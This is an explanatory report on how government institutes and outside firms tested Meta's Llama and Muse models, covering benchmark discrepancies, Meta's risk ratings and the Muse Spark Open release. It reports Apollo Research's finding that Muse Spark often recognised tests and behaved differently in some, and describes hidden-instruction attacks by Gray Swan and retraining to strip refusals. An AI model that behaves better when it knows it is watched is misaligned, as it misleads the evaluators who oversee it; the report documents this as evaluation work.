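An auditor also depends on the company in a way that CAISI does not, because Meta will choose its auditor and, under the accord, the auditor reports to a committee of Meta's board. CAISI reports its findings to the government, and it can bring in specialists from other agencies and use classified information. Microsoft described this sort of national security expertise as "uniquely held" by institutions such as CAISI and UK AISI. A private auditor might still be the better judge of a company's internal procedures, and weaker ties to the White House could be an advantage now that CAISI's independence is in question.

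## Published tests of Meta's models and who carried them out

The best-documented government test of a Meta model took place in October and November 2024. US AISI, UK AISI and Singapore's AI Safety Institute ran it jointly as a trial for the international network of such institutes. They tested Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta had released publicly on 23 July. This is probably the joint exercise that Meta's Rob Sherman later mentioned to British parliamentarians.

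### The joint test of Llama 3.1 405B

The institutes wanted to practise testing a model together before the network's first meeting, in San Francisco on 20 November. According to the International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving International Testing of Foundation Models*, they used three public benchmarks:

- GSM8K, a set of school-level maths word problems;
- SQuAD2.0, a reading test in which some questions have no answer, to see whether the model invents one;
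- MMMLU, which compares a model's performance across fourteen languages.

On GSM8K, all three institutes gave the model eight worked examples and asked it to reason step by step, but their scores differed by more than five percentage points. They shared their code and logs and traced the difference to how their software extracted the final answer and how much text it let the model write. After the correction, Singapore's score rose from 89.9% to 96.2%, close to the US institute's 96.4% and the UK institute's 94.8%.

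The gap on SQuAD2.0 was wider because the testers deliberately wrote their instructions differently. US AISI asked the model to reason step by step and spent extra time refining its prompts. It scored 82.7, against 77.5 for Singapore and 73.3 for UK AISI, which both used basic instructions. In tests for dangerous abilities, too, a low score may mean only that the testers did not try hard enough.

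US AISI alone ran MMMLU. Llama did best in English and much worse in languages with little training data, such as Yoruba and Swahili.

The tests do not show whether Llama was dangerous, because the benchmarks do not measure hacking skill or knowledge useful for weapons. The network wrote that it was not trying to produce "novel or safety-oriented results" and acknowledged that models had probably already reached the top of the range on GSM8K and SQuAD2.0. Its account does not mention Meta, so it is not evidence that Meta helped.

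### Testing without the developer's permission

An institute can download an open-weight model like anyone else, run it on its own computers and retrain it to remove the refusals, all without the developer's help or knowledge. UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* says that the institute tests open-source models where relevant. A government test of Llama is therefore very weak evidence of a working relationship with Meta.

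The joint test also came too late to affect the release, because Llama, the Meta model the institutes are known to have used in late 2024, had been available to download for more than two months when it began. The institutes tested OpenAI's o1 at almost the same time. NIST reported that US AISI and UK AISI had access to o1 for a limited period before its release on 5 December 2024, and that they gave OpenAI their findings before the launch.

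An institute can sometimes test a model after its launch but before its weights are public. The Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 and planned to publish the weights by 27 July. UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) describes a joint test of the model and refers to the release of the weights as upcoming. A developer warned during such a gap can still keep the weights private. The assessment shows that the two institutes still work together directly, even though the United States has stayed out of some of the network's exercises.

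### Meta's safety framework and risk ratings

The main published evidence on the Muse models comes from Meta itself. The company assesses them under its Advanced AI Scaling Framework, which it introduced on 8 April 2026, the day it launched Muse Spark. Meta's *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI* (2026) explains that the framework covers chemical and biological risks, cybersecurity and loss of control, and that it applies to both open and closed models. Meta promised to publish reports on how it tested its most capable models and where its evaluations fell short. The post does not mention sharing models or results with governments, but it is a short summary for general readers, and the framework itself may provide for such sharing.

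Under the framework, a model reaches the "high risk" threshold if its abilities could "substantially contribute" to a scenario with a catastrophic outcome. Meta can still release the model if safeguards bring the remaining risk down to "moderate or lower". Its three reports from 2026 reached these conclusions:

| Model | Date of report | Chemical and biological risk before safeguards | Cybersecurity risk before safeguards | Risk after safeguards |
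|---|---|---|---|---|
| Muse Spark | 28 April | High | Below high | Moderate or lower |
| Muse Spark Contemplating | 3 June | High | Below high | Moderate or lower |
| Muse Spark 1.1 | 9 July | High | High not ruled out | Moderate or lower |

Muse Spark Contemplating is a version of the first model that reasons for longer and coordinates several agents on one problem. Meta's wording on Muse Spark 1.1 varies slightly within the report. In the abstract, Meta says it could not rule out high risk in either area, while in the governance section it says the model did reach the threshold for chemical and biological risk.

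These ratings strengthen the case for government testing. Meta thought each model might contribute to a chemical or biological attack if it had no safeguards, so the decision to release it depended on how well the safeguards worked. Meta reported that Muse Spark 1.1 had a refusal score of 97.7 out of 100 on BioTIER, one of its biological safety tests. It did not describe all its protections, because that could help people get around them. The precaution is reasonable, but it prevents the public from checking Meta's conclusion, which a government institute could do in confidence.

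Meta could probably have supplied a suitable model without much difficulty, because it had already made a version of Muse Spark 1.1 without refusal training for its own tests. Other developers often give CAISI this kind of model.

However, Muse Spark 1.1 was not unusually capable. It scored 52.0% on a test of practical virology, while OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 52.1%. An institute that had already tested GPT-5.5 would have had a rough idea of what Meta's model could do, but it would still have known little about Meta's safeguards, which the "moderate or lower" rating depends on.

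### The outside testers

Meta did not do all the testing itself. Its reports and the testers' own publications describe work by several outside organisations:

- Apollo Research, which studies deceptive behaviour in AI models, tested the first Muse Spark. It found the highest rate of "evaluation awareness" it had seen, meaning that the model often recognised that it was in a test.
- An external team of human red-teamers tried to get the first Muse Spark to break its rules. They found a handful of ways to do so, and Meta fixed most of them in its Meta AI assistant before launch.
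- Deloitte, Faculty, Frontier Design and SecureBio advised on chemical and biological risks for Muse Spark Contemplating. They helped to work out possible threats, design tests and interpret the results.
- Gray Swan, an AI security company, gave its name to a set of attacks that Meta lists under third-party red-teaming. In these attacks, someone hides instructions in material that the model reads. The success rate fell from 6.1% for the first Muse Spark to 0.3% for version 1.1.
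- Irregular, a company that tests models' hacking skills, assessed both the first Muse Spark and version 1.1.

The University of Maryland's *UMD Framework Used to Test Safety of Meta's New AI Model* describes how Meta evaluated Muse Spark with PropensityBench, a benchmark developed by researchers at the university and the company Scale AI. Meta's own scientists ran the test, so it was not an outside evaluation, even though outsiders developed the benchmark.

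Apollo's finding bears most directly on government testing, because a model that recognises a test may behave better in it than in ordinary use, making the result too reassuring. Meta's *Muse Spark Safety & Preparedness Report* describes a follow-up analysis that found evidence of changed behaviour in 3 of 20 evaluations. None of the three concerned dangerous abilities or influenced the launch. Most of the affected evaluations used already public material, which Meta thought might have contributed to the effect. In Meta's internal tests of dangerous abilities, the model's output almost never mentioned being tested. Government testers could reduce the problem by using unpublished or classified material, although a model might recognise those tests too.

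Irregular's conclusions were more reassuring than Meta's cybersecurity rating. Irregular's *Assessing Meta’s Muse Spark Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* found that the model struggled to plan over long periods and to move between machines in a network. Its *Assessing Muse Spark 1.1 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* reports similar weaknesses in the newer model. Irregular judged that neither model "materially" changed the cyber threat.

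Meta reported that the success rate on Cybench's hacking challenges rose from 65.4% to 92.9% between the two versions. On CyScenarioBench, which uses more complex attack scenarios, version 1.1 succeeded only 0.5% of the time, against 26% for GPT-5.5. Meta's rating was probably cautious, since the company said only that it could not rule out high risk. A test by CAISI could have given a third opinion from people with access to intelligence about real attackers.

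Outside testing can itself go wrong: in August 2026, a contractor's test of Muse Spark 1.1 reached another company's systems.

### Muse Spark Open

Meta returned to open weights for its larger models on 15 October 2026, when it released Muse Spark Open. Meta called the model the most capable American open-weight model to date, though not Meta's best. Three days earlier, Meta's *Muse Wonder* (2026) had introduced a more capable series.

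Riley (2026) reported in *Meta releases 816B-parameter Muse Spark Open for coding and agent work* that Meta had built the open model from Muse Spark 1.2, which came out in August, and had given it extra safety training. CAISI and UK AISI therefore had about two months to study Muse Spark 1.2, much as they studied Kimi K3, but there is no public sign that they did. Such a test would have missed the effects of the extra safety training, so it could not have fully replaced early access to the open model.

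In *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026), Meta wrote that it had evaluated the model under the Meta Superintelligence Scaling Framework, apparently the successor to the framework from April, and that the model met the thresholds for release. Meta did not name an outside tester in the post, but it referred readers to the model card, a technical summary published with the weights, for detailed results. The omission is therefore weak evidence that nobody outside Meta tested the model. Meta also promised a full evaluation report "soon", so people could download the weights before they could read that report.

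The safety case for Muse Spark Open needs more than the earlier reports. Some of the safeguards for Muse Spark 1.1 depended on Meta running the model, such as detecting persistent misuse and following a user's activity over time. Meta can't do either for a copy on someone else's computer. The open model can run on two Apple desktop computers, and Meta encourages developers to train it further, which can also weaken its refusals.

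According to Meta's *Muse Spark Contemplating Safety & Preparedness Report* (2026), the company did not test the effects of malicious retraining on that model because users did not have access to its weights. Users of Muse Spark Open do have access to the weights, and the release post mentions the extra safety training but does not describe a test of whether it survives deliberate retraining. An outside tester would need to examine this before release.

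### How much the reports' silence proves

The three Muse Spark reports have no chapter or section on government testing. The abstract of the April report mentions Apollo but neither CAISI nor UK AISI, and the governance sections of the June and July reports do not mention the institutes either. The technical chapters could still mention them in passing, since the April report alone runs to more than 150 pages. In June, Meta described internal oversight by its chief AI officer and its director of alignment and risk, with help from its legal, policy, risk and compliance teams.

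Meta had reason to mention a government test if it was free to do so, because an institute's confirmation that its safeguards worked would have supported its decision to release the models. Meta also does not seem to leave out outside work because it is unflattering, since it put Apollo's finding in the abstract. Companies that work with the institutes are not generally required to keep that work secret. OpenAI has published examples of its work with both, including joint attempts to defeat its safeguards against biological misuse.

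A company can't always publish what it would like to, because a test might involve classified information or the institute might ask for confidentiality. Officials said in June that companies had been submitting models informally, and the "small set of external users" who had early access to Muse Spark 1.1 could in principle have included government testers. The April and June reports predate Meta's statement that it hoped to sign an agreement, so one would not expect them to describe testing under such an agreement.

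The lack of any mention is moderate evidence that no government institute ran a major test that Meta was free to discuss, but only weak evidence that no government tester saw the models before launch.
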